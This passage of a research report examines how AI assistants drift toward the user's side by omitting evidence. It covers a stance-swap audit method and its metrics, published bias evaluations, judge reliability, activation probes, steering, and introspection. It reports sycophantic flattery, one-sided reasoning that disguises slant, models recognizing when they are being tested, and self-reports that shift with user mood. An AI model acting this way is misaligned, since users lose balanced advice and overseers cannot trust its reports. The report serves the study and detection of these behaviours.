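Collecting ratings from people on both sides doesn't solve the problem. Suppose opinions on banning phones in schools run from −5 (strongly against) to +5 (strongly in favour), with a fair summary of the evidence at 0. Half the users are at +3 and half at −3. As an extreme case, suppose users judge an answer's slant by its distance from their own position.

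| Assistant | Slant seen by supporters | Slant seen by opponents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives a balanced answer, at 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always favours a ban, at +3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Gives each user an answer at the user's own position | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant that changes sides for each user appears perfectly impartial. The balanced assistant gets the same average score as one that always favours a ban.

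Real users probably correct somewhat for their own opinions. If they judged answers from a point halfway between their own position and the evidence, they would see 1.5 points of slant in both the balanced assistant and the one that takes each user's side. They would rate the balanced assistant as less slanted only if they judged from a point closer to the evidence than to their own views.

*News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study suggesting that balanced news chatbots can earn trust from people of varying ideological backgrounds. A chatbot that presents several viewpoints may seem less hostile than the disagreeable ones in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, which were instructed to question the participant's beliefs. Users who react badly to a challenge might therefore still accept a neutral adviser in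 some settings.

A high rating can also reflect something the user legitimately wanted. Someone who has had a terrible day may want comfort before advice, and an assistant that provides it hasn't necessarily misled anyone. But a single satisfaction score can't distinguish a user who appreciated the comfort from one who wrongly believed the assistant had weighed both sides.

### Ordinary assistants and longer use

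Most of the agreeable chatbots in these experiments were told to agree, so their effects might not carry over to an assistant on its default settings. Cheng and colleagues partly addressed this by checking that the endorsing AI in their live chat endorsed actions about as often as leading commercial models. But two assistants can endorse users equally often and still differ in what they leave out.

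Hall and Hart (2026) compared default and instructed chatbots in Computers in Human Behavior. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, each of their 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default behaviour.

People who used the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot was similar to the validating one in how much people liked it and enjoyed the conversation, and in how deeply they engaged with the problem. This matches what Batista and Griffiths found with the number puzzle.

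Together, these results make it less likely that the harm comes only from artificial instructions. They don't show that a default assistant is as one-sided as one instructed to agree. Hall and Hart measured people's reactions, and people might enjoy a default chatbot because it is polite and fluent. Each participant had only one conversation, about one kind of problem, and people can feel they have learned something without making a better decision.

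Cheng and colleagues and Rathje and colleagues also measured effects soon after a conversation, so their results don't show how long those effects last. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five experiments involving 3,075 people, including one that followed a representative US sample for three weeks. It found that sycophantic AI gave people immediate emotional support but changed how they approached their closest relationships. This suggests a more lasting effect on relationships, but it doesn't show whether people continue to hold a one-sided view of the evidence.

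Even a brief effect can matter if someone acts before it fades. Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the previous month. Of the 449 who had used it for mental health or counselling, 17.8% said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey did not measure whether the advice was one-sided, and respondents might not have been able to tell.

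## Detecting the change by comparing answers to different users

Users can't reliably tell a slanted answer from a fair one, and an outside auditor who reads a single transcript may do little better, because the same text can have different causes. The answer to the manager who favours a four-day week listed five benefits and one cost. The evidence itself might be that lopsided, the assistant might favour shorter weeks whoever is asking (a fixed lean), or it might have sided with the manager because of what he said he wanted (role slippage).

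A list of the ten relevant findings shows four costs that the answer left out, which rules out lopsided evidence as the reason for its slant. To tell a fixed lean from slippage toward the user, the auditor also needs to know what the assistant tells a manager who opposes the idea. If he hears the same five benefits and one cost, the assistant has a fixed lean, but if he hears mostly costs, it is following the user.

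### The stance-swap test

In a stance-swap test, the auditor asks the same question for users with opposite stances and compares the answers. For the four-day week, it could work like this:

1. Before seeing any answers, people on both sides of the question agree on a list of findings that a good adviser would report.
2. The auditor writes three prompts that give the same facts about the company and ask for a balanced assessment. One adds nothing, one says that the manager is keen on the change, and one says that he is against it. Each prompt goes into a new conversation with memory switched off, and the auditor runs it several times because answers vary.
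3. An assistant to the auditor removes phrases that reveal the user's stance, such as "since you're keen", and shuffles the answers. Scorers then tick off the findings that each answer reports. They rate the framing separately, looking at hedging, order, space and the closing line.
4. The simulated managers push back in matching words, without adding evidence, and the scorers repeat the exercise after each reply.
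5. Someone else checks whether the assistant ever said that it was now arguing for one side. If it did, the answer may still be lopsided, but the advocacy is not hidden.

The auditor can put the ten findings in the prompt or leave the assistant to find them. Supplying them makes omissions easier to interpret but also rarer, since the models in *JANUS* kept nearly every fact when they had only six to summarize. Not supplying them is closer to ordinary use. The assistant may then omit a finding because it doesn't know about it, but this should affect its answers to both managers about equally.

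A thorough test would also convey the user's stance in other ways, such as through a stored profile, because Fu and colleagues found that models that don't adjust their answers to a user's stated opinions may still adjust them to the user's identity.

### Measuring lean and slippage

A simple measure can separate the two kinds of slant. For each answer, let b be the share of the supporting findings that it reports minus the share of the opposing findings:

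b = (supporting findings reported / all supporting findings) − (opposing findings reported / all opposing findings)

The result, b, lies between −1 and +1, and is zero when the answer reports the same share of the findings on each side. An answer that reported all ten findings would therefore score zero even if nine of them had been favourable.

Suppose the assistant gives the two managers these answers:

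| User | Supporting findings reported | Opposing findings reported | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of a four-day week | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Opponent | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 |

The fixed lean is the average of the two scores, and the slippage is half the difference between them:

lean = (0.8 + (−0.4)) / 2 = 0.2

slippage = (0.8 − (−0.4)) / 2 = 0.6

On average, the assistant leans slightly towards a four-day week, but its coverage moves 0.6 from that midpoint towards whichever side the user is on. An auditor who only averaged the answers would find the slight lean but miss this shift, which is the larger problem. Negative slippage would mean that the assistant argues against its users, as one of Fu and colleagues' models did.

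The neutral user's answer shows whether the assistant moves equally far for both sides. Suppose that answer reports four of the five findings on each side, so b is zero. The assistant has then moved 0.8 for the supporter but only 0.4 for the opponent. The lean of 0.2 comes entirely from moving further for supporters, and a test with only neutral users would have found no lean.

Slippage can also appear by chance. If b has a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs of the same prompt, comparing one answer per manager gives a standard error of about 0.21, so a measured slippage of 0.2 could easily be noise. With 20 answers per manager, the standard error falls to about 0.05.

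The measure doesn't capture wording, so the auditor needs to apply the same two formulas to the framing scores. In *JANUS*, most of the slant was in the framing, and b alone would have been close to zero. The auditor also needs to report total coverage, because an assistant that tells every user only one benefit and one drawback also scores zero.

### Tests that leave out the user's opinion

Some widely reported tests of political bias measure only a fixed lean. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that the Post asked six models political questions with personalization switched off and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter noted whether each answer included a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning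 arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a larger study with a different result. Six models wrote roughly 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues, using 77 writing tasks such as analyses and social media posts. Most models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT's texts were mostly neutral. The studies differ in country and task, and a 30-word limit leaves little room for a second side, so the measured lean depends heavily on the test's method.

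A good result with a neutral user is also a poor predictor of how a model will respond to a user with an opinion. Vetto, a company that evaluates AI models, tested five models in conversations of 26 to 30 messages with simulated users who pressed their political views. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most balanced model in the Washington Post's test, kept its initial position in only 4% of these conversations. GPT-5.5 did so in 6%, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 in 32%, and Grok 4.3 in 61%. In one conversation, the simulated user was a nurse with strong Democratic views who wanted Gemini to confirm that the economy had been better under Biden than under Trump. Gemini first said that there was no universally accepted answer, but later told her, "You are absolutely right."

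When a user asked them to compare policies, the same models covered the options in similar depth 85 to 96% of the time. A test limited to those comparisons would have passed models that went on to take the user's side.

Vetto's test comes close to a stance-swap test because its 54 simulated users were spread evenly across left, centre and right on both economic and social questions. But supporters and opponents did not discuss the same question under matched conditions. Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate was 18 points higher with economically right-leaning users than with left-leaning ones, while Grok 4.3's was 14 points higher with left-leaning users. Vetto suggests that models may yield more easily to pressure that matches their own lean. That would be the uneven movement in the example above, but Vetto warns that some topics may have been harder than others.

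### OpenAI's political bias evaluation

OpenAI published an evaluation in October 2025 that varies the user's political slant. It has about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged in each direction. In the charged liberal version of a question about the American border, the user asks why the country is "funding racist border militarization", and in the charged conservative version, the user says the country is "being invaded".

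GPT-5 thinking, one of the company's own models, graded each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to engage without a good reason

The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero.

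The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. The bias was most often personal opinion, uneven coverage or amplification of the user's stance. Amplifying the user's stance is almost by definition drift toward advocacy, so the evaluation can detect a slant that follows the user, at least when the slant is open.

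OpenAI's evaluation would be less reliable at detecting a quiet omission. The five versions of a question often ask for different things. For example, one version of the border question asks about the costs of an open border, and another asks why conservatives oppose immigration. Fair answers to these would contain different facts, so an auditor can't compare their coverage directly. OpenAI instead grades each answer by itself, and its grader can mark down a missing argument only if it detects the omission. The published overall score measures the amount of bias but not its direction, so it can't distinguish a consistent political lean from drift toward each user's side. The evaluation also leaves out web search, so it would miss a one-sided choice of sources.

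OpenAI estimated separately that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure does not measure how often a user with a political opinion gets a slanted answer. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, refers to the 2025 evaluation and gives no new scores.

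### Anthropic's even-handedness evaluation

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, each approaching a topic from opposing sides. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on even-handedness, how often they acknowledged opposing views, and how often the model refused. Even-handedness means that both answers in a pair are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported.

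| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The even-handedness score rewards equal treatment of the two sides, even though the pairs resemble a stance-swap test, and an assistant can treat both sides equally by flattering both. For example, an assistant might tell supporters of a policy about five benefits and one cost, and opponents about one benefit and five costs. Its lean would be zero and its slippage 0.8, but the pair could still earn a top score because both answers are equally detailed and helpful.

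That would be the right result for many of Anthropic's prompts, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay wants advocacy, and an assistant should write equally good essays for both sides. But users who ask for an evaluation of the evidence should get the same findings whichever side they are on. The measure of opposing views could catch some omissions. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, but these rates mix essays with evaluations, so they can't show how often a model left out evidence it should have reported. Anthropic has released the prompts, and researchers could turn the analytical ones into a stance-swap test by listing the evidence for each topic.

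Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% on the evaluation without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from more equal treatment of requests for funny political stories and requests to persuade the user. Both are requests for advocacy, so the gain is little evidence about neutral advice.

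The automated news site The Stochastic Parrot reports in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) that Anthropic published an even-handedness score of 99% for its Claude 5.5 models in October 2026. The site could not find how many prompt pairs or what grader Anthropic used. It ran 36 mirrored pairs of its own on two of the models, and a judge from another company found 34 to 36 of them even-handed. With so few pairs, a model that passes 34 could have a true rate anywhere from about 82% to 98%.

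Anthropic's even-handedness evaluation also covers only one reply per prompt, so it would miss the gradual drift that Vetto measured. Anthropic introduced longer test conversations about election integrity when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, but the even-handedness evaluation still uses the original pairs.

### How far to trust the judges

Counting findings is fairly mechanical, but assessing framing takes judgement, and most of these evaluations use a language model for that. The model may score warmth as bias. Pulipaka and colleagues designed *FIGS*, their test of sycophancy in conversations with five user messages, to avoid this by scoring each conversation separately for sycophancy and for how well the assistant responded to the user's feelings.

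To test whether the separation worked, the researchers had a model write 50 pairs of replies to people seeking advice. Both replies in a pair opened with the same sympathetic sentence and gave the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion the facts supported and the other simply endorsed the user. An earlier test, *ELEPHANT*, which counts emotional validation as a sign of sycophancy, flagged all 50 of the sound replies and 48 of the endorsing ones. The *FIGS* judge flagged none of the sound replies and 48 of the endorsing ones. *ELEPHANT* also has a score for accepting the user's framing, which separated these pairs much better. But in a second experiment with more varied styles, that score flagged at least 70% of the sound replies in every style.

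The *FIGS* judge also has to distinguish giving in to the user from responding to new evidence. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 55 scenarios in which the user produces good new evidence partway through that may justify changing sides. A method that counts every change of side as a failure flagged 25 of these conversations, but the *FIGS* judge passed 14 of them. It also failed nine conversations in which the assistant never changed sides but kept accommodating the user in smaller ways.

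The researchers then compared the judge's scores, which run from 1 to 4, with human scores. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level expected by chance.

| Comparison | Sycophancy | Response to feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and the median of three people | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| One person and another | 0.60 | 0.61 |
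| Judge and one person, on new conversations | 0.63 | 0.66 |

In the last row, which is the fairer comparison, the judge agrees with people about as well as another human rater does. It seems to do better than that in the first two rows, but they are not quite comparable, because the median of three ratings is less erratic than any one person's rating and so is easier to match.

That is good enough to compare models on *FIGS*, but *FIGS* can't identify role slippage by itself. Each scenario has a user on one side and no matching user on the other. The judge also checks whether the assistant's claims go beyond what the conversation supports, so it may miss a study that nobody mentioned. It rates a failure's severity by whether the advice would change without the sentence that most favours the user. When the fault is an omission, there may be no such sentence.

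The choice of judge can greatly affect the results even when questions have known answers. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated an older test in which a model answers questions in mathematics and medicine and is then given a rebuttal with a made-up citation. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found that the model's answer had changed between right and wrong in 93 of 400 cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 40 such changes in the same set of answers, and the two judges agreed on only 29 of them.

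When Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as graders, they gave the same verdict on even-handedness for 92% of pairs of answers, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But the six models tested averaged about 90% on even-handedness, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. In Vetto's test, all four judges agreed on only 55 to 66% of verdicts, although each ranked the five models in the same order.

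Judges can also agree because they share a bias. The stance-swap measure partly protects against this. If a judge scores every answer 0.1 too far towards one side, the lean is off by 0.1 but the slippage is still correct. Both are wrong if the judge is less sensitive to slant in one direction. Suppose a judge misses half the slant in the opponent's answer and scores it −0.2 instead of −0.4. The measured slippage then falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the lean rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

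Having people from both political sides score the answers is a useful check. Harrison (2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. When people with opposite politics agree on the direction of a slant, their own loyalties are less likely to explain their judgment.

### Where the test can mislead

People may disagree about what belongs on the list of evidence. Someone might argue that complaints from part-time staff reflect one badly run trial and shouldn't count. The auditor can then recalculate the result without each disputed finding. In the worked example, dropping any one of the ten findings leaves the slippage between 0.55 and 0.8, so the conclusion holds. On some questions, though, the two sides reject most of each other's evidence, and no list will satisfy both. The auditor can still compare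 the answers the two users get, but can't tell which is closer to a fair one.

A four-day week raises problems for a hospital ward that it doesn't raise for a design studio, so an assistant should advise their managers differently. The prompts must therefore hold the facts about the company constant and change only the stance. But a stance can also carry information. If a manager is keen because a trial in his own company went well, that trial is evidence and should affect the advice. A supporter who has already listed every benefit may also need to hear more about the costs, which would produce negative slippage even though the advice is sound.

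A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often tell evaluations from real use, even when it did not say so. He agrees with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, but expects later models to get better at telling the two apart. In a stance-swap test, the model sees only one user at a time, so it can't spot the mirrored prompt, but a tidy question about a famous controversy may still look like a test. Developers could make the test harder to recognize by starting from real conversations, with users' permission, and changing only the sentences that reveal the user's stance.

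### What users and deployers can run

None of this requires access to a model's internals. The manager can open a new conversation with memory switched off, give the same facts about his company and say that he is against a four-day week. He can then look for findings that appear in only one of the two answers. A single pair of answers is too noisy to measure slippage precisely, but it can still be useful. In the worked example, the supporter's answer contains all five benefits and the opponent's contains four of the five costs, so a manager who reads both will see at least nine of the ten findings.

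A company that deploys an assistant has the resources to run a thorough test. It might choose 20 questions that its customers ask, have its experts list the evidence on each, and run every question ten times for a neutral user, a supporter and an opponent. With five replies per conversation, that comes to 3,000 replies. Two judges from different developers could score them all, and people could check a sample, including every answer on which the judges disagree. The company should test the assistant with the same system prompt, search tools and memory that customers will use, and repeat the test whenever any of these changes. Each change behind the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew had looked beneficial on its own, so testing the parts separately is not enough.

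## Detecting the change from reasoning text and internal activations

The stance-swap test needs at least two conversations about the same question. A detector that could spot role slippage within a single conversation would take fewer resources, and a developer could run it while people use the assistant. It would have two sources of evidence besides the answer. One is the reasoning that many models write before they answer, though users often see only a summary of it. The other is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each word. Only the developer, or someone running a model with public weights, can read the activations.

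Researchers usually read activations with a probe, which is a small classifier. They collect replies that have some property and replies that lack it, record the activations for each, and find weights that separate the two groups. The simplest probe adds up the weighted activations from one layer of the network:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + c

A high score means the reply probably has the property. The probe learns whatever distinguishes the two groups of examples, so what it can detect depends on how the researchers labelled them.

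### How reasoning can disguise a slant

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* tested whether reasoning makes models less sycophantic. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5, o3-mini and three small open models, all six now well behind the best. They answered about 3,000 multiple-choice questions with correct answers, such as mathematics problems, and about 3,000 without, such as moral dilemmas. Each model answered first under a neutral prompt, then again with a cue for a different option, either "I think the answer is..." or a suggestion from a Stanford professor. Switching to that option counted as sycophancy. The researchers ran every version with and without step-by-step reasoning.

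Reasoning usually helped on questions with correct answers. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5 gave up 38% of its correct answers without reasoning and 8% with it. Four other models also improved, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet got worse, giving up 8% without reasoning and 17% with it.

The researchers conclude that reasoning generally reduces sycophancy. But their combined counts for the six models show no reduction when a user gives an opinion on a question with no correct answer, which is the case most like role slippage.

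| Type of question | Source of the cue | Sycophantic answers that reasoning removed | Sycophantic answers that reasoning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | User | 923 | 444 |
| Correct answer | Professor | 1,610 | 347 |
| No correct answer | User | 1,705 | 1,834 |
| No correct answer | Professor | 4,229 | 551 |

The models differed in this exceptional case. Reasoning moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the user's side 615 times and away from it 7 times, but moved Qwen 2.5 to the user's side 86 times and away from it 624 times. A different choice of models could therefore have reversed the total.

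To find out how the reasoning justified sycophantic answers, three doctoral students read 200 examples and named the fault in each. GPT-4o grouped their labels into categories, and the students and an AI judge then classified the same examples. The students agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.83) and fairly closely with the judge (0.73), so the researchers had the judge classify the rest.

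On questions with correct answers, the most common fault was inconsistency, which a careful reader could catch: the reasoning supported a different option, or none, but the conclusion matched the user's. On questions without correct answers, the most common fault was one-sidedness. In one example, a novelist feels guilty about enjoying writing torture scenes that are crucial to the book, and the user thinks the novelist should stop. Qwen 2.5's reasoning had five headings, including mental health and creative integrity, and nearly every one contained a reason to stop. The scenes' importance to the story was mentioned only in passing.

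The style of the reasoning gave little away. Its length, vocabulary, sentence structure and sentiment hardly changed when the prompt contained a cue.

The classification describes disguised reasoning but doesn't test whether a monitor could recognize it. The students and the judge saw only reasoning that had led to a sycophantic answer, and the judge's instructions labeled the chosen option "biased" and asked for the flaw. A model that would have advised any user to cut the torture scenes might have written the same five headings.

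### Telling influence from honest agreement

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tried to separate these two cases. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's suggestion. They called a model's reasoning motivated if it chose the hinted option only when it saw the hint, and aligned if it chose that option either way. They then removed the examples whose reasoning mentioned the hint and trained probes to tell motivated reasoning from the rest.

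A probe that read the activations before the model had written any reasoning detected the hint's influence about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small language model, did after reading all the reasoning. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better. The activations therefore contained evidence of the hint's influence that GPT-5 nano could not find in the text, though a stronger monitor might have found more.

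The early probe isn't conclusive, because a model's preference may change as it reasons. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* tracked which option three open models favoured at each stage of their reasoning. In some cases an initial preference for the user's option faded, and in others a preference for that option appeared only partway through.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also found that a probe could identify the hinted option from the final activations with over 86% accuracy in two of the three models, even when the model had rejected the hint. So detecting the user's opinion with a probe does not show that the assistant has become the user's advocate. A neutral adviser may also need to track that opinion, if only to know which objections the user hasn't considered.

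### What sycophancy probes detect

Three other studies trained probes for sycophancy itself, but none labelled selective use of evidence. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, 2026) labelled explicit agreement after a user pushed back. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, 2026) labelled replies that a model had rewritten to be more or less sycophantic. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (*Gotta Catch them all*, 2026) labelled the personality they told a model to adopt.

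The table shows how well the probes worked on examples similar to their training data and on examples that differed from it. AUC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen sycophantic reply a higher score than a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Study | Model | Similar examples | Different examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baez and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | AUC 0.93–0.98 | AUC 0.87–0.91 |
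| Baez and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | AUC 0.91–0.92 | AUC 0.61–0.70 |
| Bohacek and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 98% correct | 98–100% correct |
| Jain, Yost and Abdullah | Gemma 2 9B | 100% correct | 33–45% correct (chance is 33%) |

Baez and colleagues studied two kinds of agreement. In the factual kind, the model corrected a user's false claim, then accepted it. In the opinion kind, it disagreed or stayed neutral, then endorsed the user's opinion as its own. The "different examples" in the table are of the kind the probe was not trained on. Gemma seems to represent the two kinds similarly, but Llama does not, so a probe that detects Llama accepting false claims could miss most of Llama's drift on contested questions.

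These probes would be poorly suited to finding omissions even in Gemma. To remove irrelevant text, Baez and colleagues cut each reply off soon after the model stated its position. One reply they labelled non-sycophantic acknowledges that the user disagrees, then ends with an offer to "unpack this". A factual sycophant would choose its evidence in the explanation that followed, which was not part of the probe's input. Open agreement is also easy to detect without a probe. A simple classifier using only the words in the replies had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97, at most 0.08 below the probes.

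Bohacek and colleagues had Llama rewrite each neutral answer three times to be steadily more sycophantic and three times to be steadily less so. They split the activations into thousands of features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text, and kept those that grew steadily stronger across the rewrites. A classifier using these features could tell sycophantic, neutral and rejecting answers apart even on new topics such as office life. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, classified only 54 to 87% correctly. The comparison may be unfair because the "neutral" answers were already quite sycophantic, averaging 6 on a separate scale from −10 to +10.

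The features mostly responded to gushing praise, such as strings of superlatives and grand titles. Their total activity correlated at 0.75 with overt flattery, but at only 0.03 with conformity to the user's beliefs and 0.03 with failure to correct a false assumption. Randomly chosen features did no worse on the last two. The rewriting process helps explain this, since its most extreme outputs were full of flattery but conformed less to the user's beliefs than the neutral answers did. The detector would respond only weakly to an assistant that calmly told the manager about five benefits and one drawback of a four-day week.

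Jain, Yost and Abdullah argue that sycophancy has several distinct forms. They gave Gemma 948 social situations under prompts that made it agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. An AI judge that read only the replies identified which of five prompts had been used 58% of the time, while a probe that read Gemma's activations was always right. But the probe used activations from the end of the prompt, before Gemma had replied, so it may simply have detected the instructions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found the same problem in lie detection, where probes could identify which instruction a model had received even from responses that contained no claim to lie about.

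The researchers checked for this with 80 scenarios that had no personality prompt. The original probe did little better than chance on them, but adjusting for overall differences between the two sets of activations raised its accuracy to 82% at the best layer. A new probe trained on the 80 scenarios was 97% accurate at the layer where the researchers had found the types most distinct. But each type had its own kind of scenario, such as a hostile colleague or a chance of promotion, so the new probe may have detected the situation rather than the model's response to it.

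### Why lie detectors don't fill the gap

Probes for deception may miss a covert change of role. Many of them are in effect trained to detect false statements, as *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out, and a factual sycophant makes none. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes a probe trained only on deceptive omissions, which is closer to what an auditor would need. But even that probe could miss the change, because an assistant can omit evidence without trying to deceive anyone.

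Probes also transfer unreliably to new data. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that a probe that is nearly perfect on familiar data can do worse than chance elsewhere. Even a detector with a high AUC can miss many cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a detector for falsification, concealment and equivocation by AI agents had an AUC of 0.94, but it caught only 36% of the deceptive cases when set to flag 2% of neutral turns by mistake. At those rates, if one answer in twenty were slanted, about half of the detector's flags would be false alarms.

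A probe for role slippage would need different labels. Researchers could run stance-swap tests on many topics and label each full answer by how far its selection of evidence shifted towards the user's side. They would then train the probe on supporters' conversations, to distinguish those in which the model slipped from those in which it did not. Because users in both groups would hold the same stance, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing it.

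### What steering changed

A probe can show that activations go together with a behaviour, but not that they cause it. To test for a cause, researchers change the activations while the model is writing, which is called steering. A common method subtracts the average activations for non-sycophantic replies from the average for sycophantic ones. The result is a direction v, and the researchers push the model away from sycophancy by replacing its activations a with:

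a′ = a − k × v

The number k sets the strength of the push, and a negative k makes the model more sycophantic.

Baez and colleagues could change Gemma's rate of agreement on either facts or opinions by 64 to 82 percentage points, even with a direction learned from the other kind of agreement. In Llama, a direction learned from the same kind changed the rate by 22 points for facts and 59 for opinions, but one learned from the other kind changed it by only 11 and 19. Steering Llama with the two directions separately reduced agreement to 9% for facts and 7% for opinions, compared with 11% and 14% for a single combined direction.

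Bohacek and colleagues switched off the features they had linked to sycophancy. Llama then scored 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1 based on *ELEPHANT*, where lower is less sycophantic. Simply instructing the model not to be sycophantic also gave 0.33, while an older steering method gave 0.43. Since *ELEPHANT* penalizes emotional validation, some of the difference between the steering methods may come from a change in warmth.

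Jain, Yost and Abdullah added the main directions for approval-seeking sycophancy to a neutral run of Gemma, which reproduced about 98% of that type's effect. But removing a type's directions from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of removing the whole layer's output. The model apparently has other ways to produce the same behaviour, so removing those directions may not stop it. The researchers did not try to steer Gemma from one type of sycophancy to another.

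None of these experiments measured whether steering made a model report more adverse evidence. Steering, like a training penalty on detected agreement, might not change which evidence the model reports.

### Whether a model can report its own slip

Even a reliable detector of role slippage would not show that the model intended to mislead. Suppose a manager is enthusiastic about a four-day week, and the assistant leaves out four drawbacks that were among ten relevant findings. The assistant may have recalled all ten and dropped those four. Or the manager's enthusiasm may have made it more likely to recall favourable findings, so that it never recalled the four drawbacks and did not knowingly conceal them.

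The second case is plausible because an opinion can influence an answer through a fairly simple mechanism. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that certain components carry the user's opinion forward to the answer. When the opinion states which answer the user prefers, the same components do this however the user phrases it. This process doesn't require the model to represent that it is slanting the answer.

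This limits what a model can disclose. The assistant can report that it has begun to argue for the manager's side only if it recognizes that it would have told an opponent something different. It may have no reason to consider that hypothetical conversation while answering the manager.

Training can make a model better at detecting this change. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) added an "observer" role to Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. The observer uses the same network as the assistant but only answers questions about the assistant's behaviour. The researchers trained it by checking its answers against what the assistant did. In one of the five tests, the observer had to say whether the assistant had shifted its verdict on a moral dilemma towards the user's view.

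The observer's AUC averaged 0.91 over the five tests, compared with 0.78 for asking the assistant about its own behaviour and 0.83 for asking an outside model that read the transcript. The observer's advantage on the sycophancy test was among its largest. Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen reached only 0.65 and 0.68, which suggests that sharing the assistant's network helps. The assistant's activations seem to contain information about its own shifts that the assistant does not reliably report when asked. But the sycophancy test covered changes of verdict, and omissions may be harder for an assistant to report, especially if it never recalled the omitted finding.

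A user who asks "did you slant that towards me?" should therefore not put much weight on the reply. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can sometimes report their internal states accurately, but warns that they may also make such reports up. The reports can also be sycophantic. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models gave different accounts of their own state when a tool's description implied that they should feel better, though the task was the same. An assistant may likewise confess or reassure depending on whether a manager sounds suspicious or satisfied, regardless of what it left out.

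In a stricter test, an observer would predict which findings the assistant would have given an opponent of the four-day week. Researchers would then pose as an opponent, ask the assistant the same question, and compare its answer with the prediction. If the observer could predict how the assistant's answers to the two sides differ on topics it had not seen in training, the assistant could use the same information to warn the user.

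## Whether telling users about the role reduces its influence

An assistant can't reliably tell users about drift that it can't reliably recognize, but a company can warn them in advance. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require or propose such warnings. Developers tell a model its role in the hope of changing its answers, whereas telling users about the role leaves the answers unchanged and relies on users to correct for the slant.

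To do that, the user needs to know which way the answer is slanted and roughly how much. The table shows four messages that the manager who favours a four-day week might see with his list of five benefits and one drawback.

| Message | Example | What it tells him about the slant |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | "You are chatting with an AI" | Nothing |
| Sycophancy warning | "This assistant may agree with you even when you are wrong" | It could run his way, but perhaps not in this answer |
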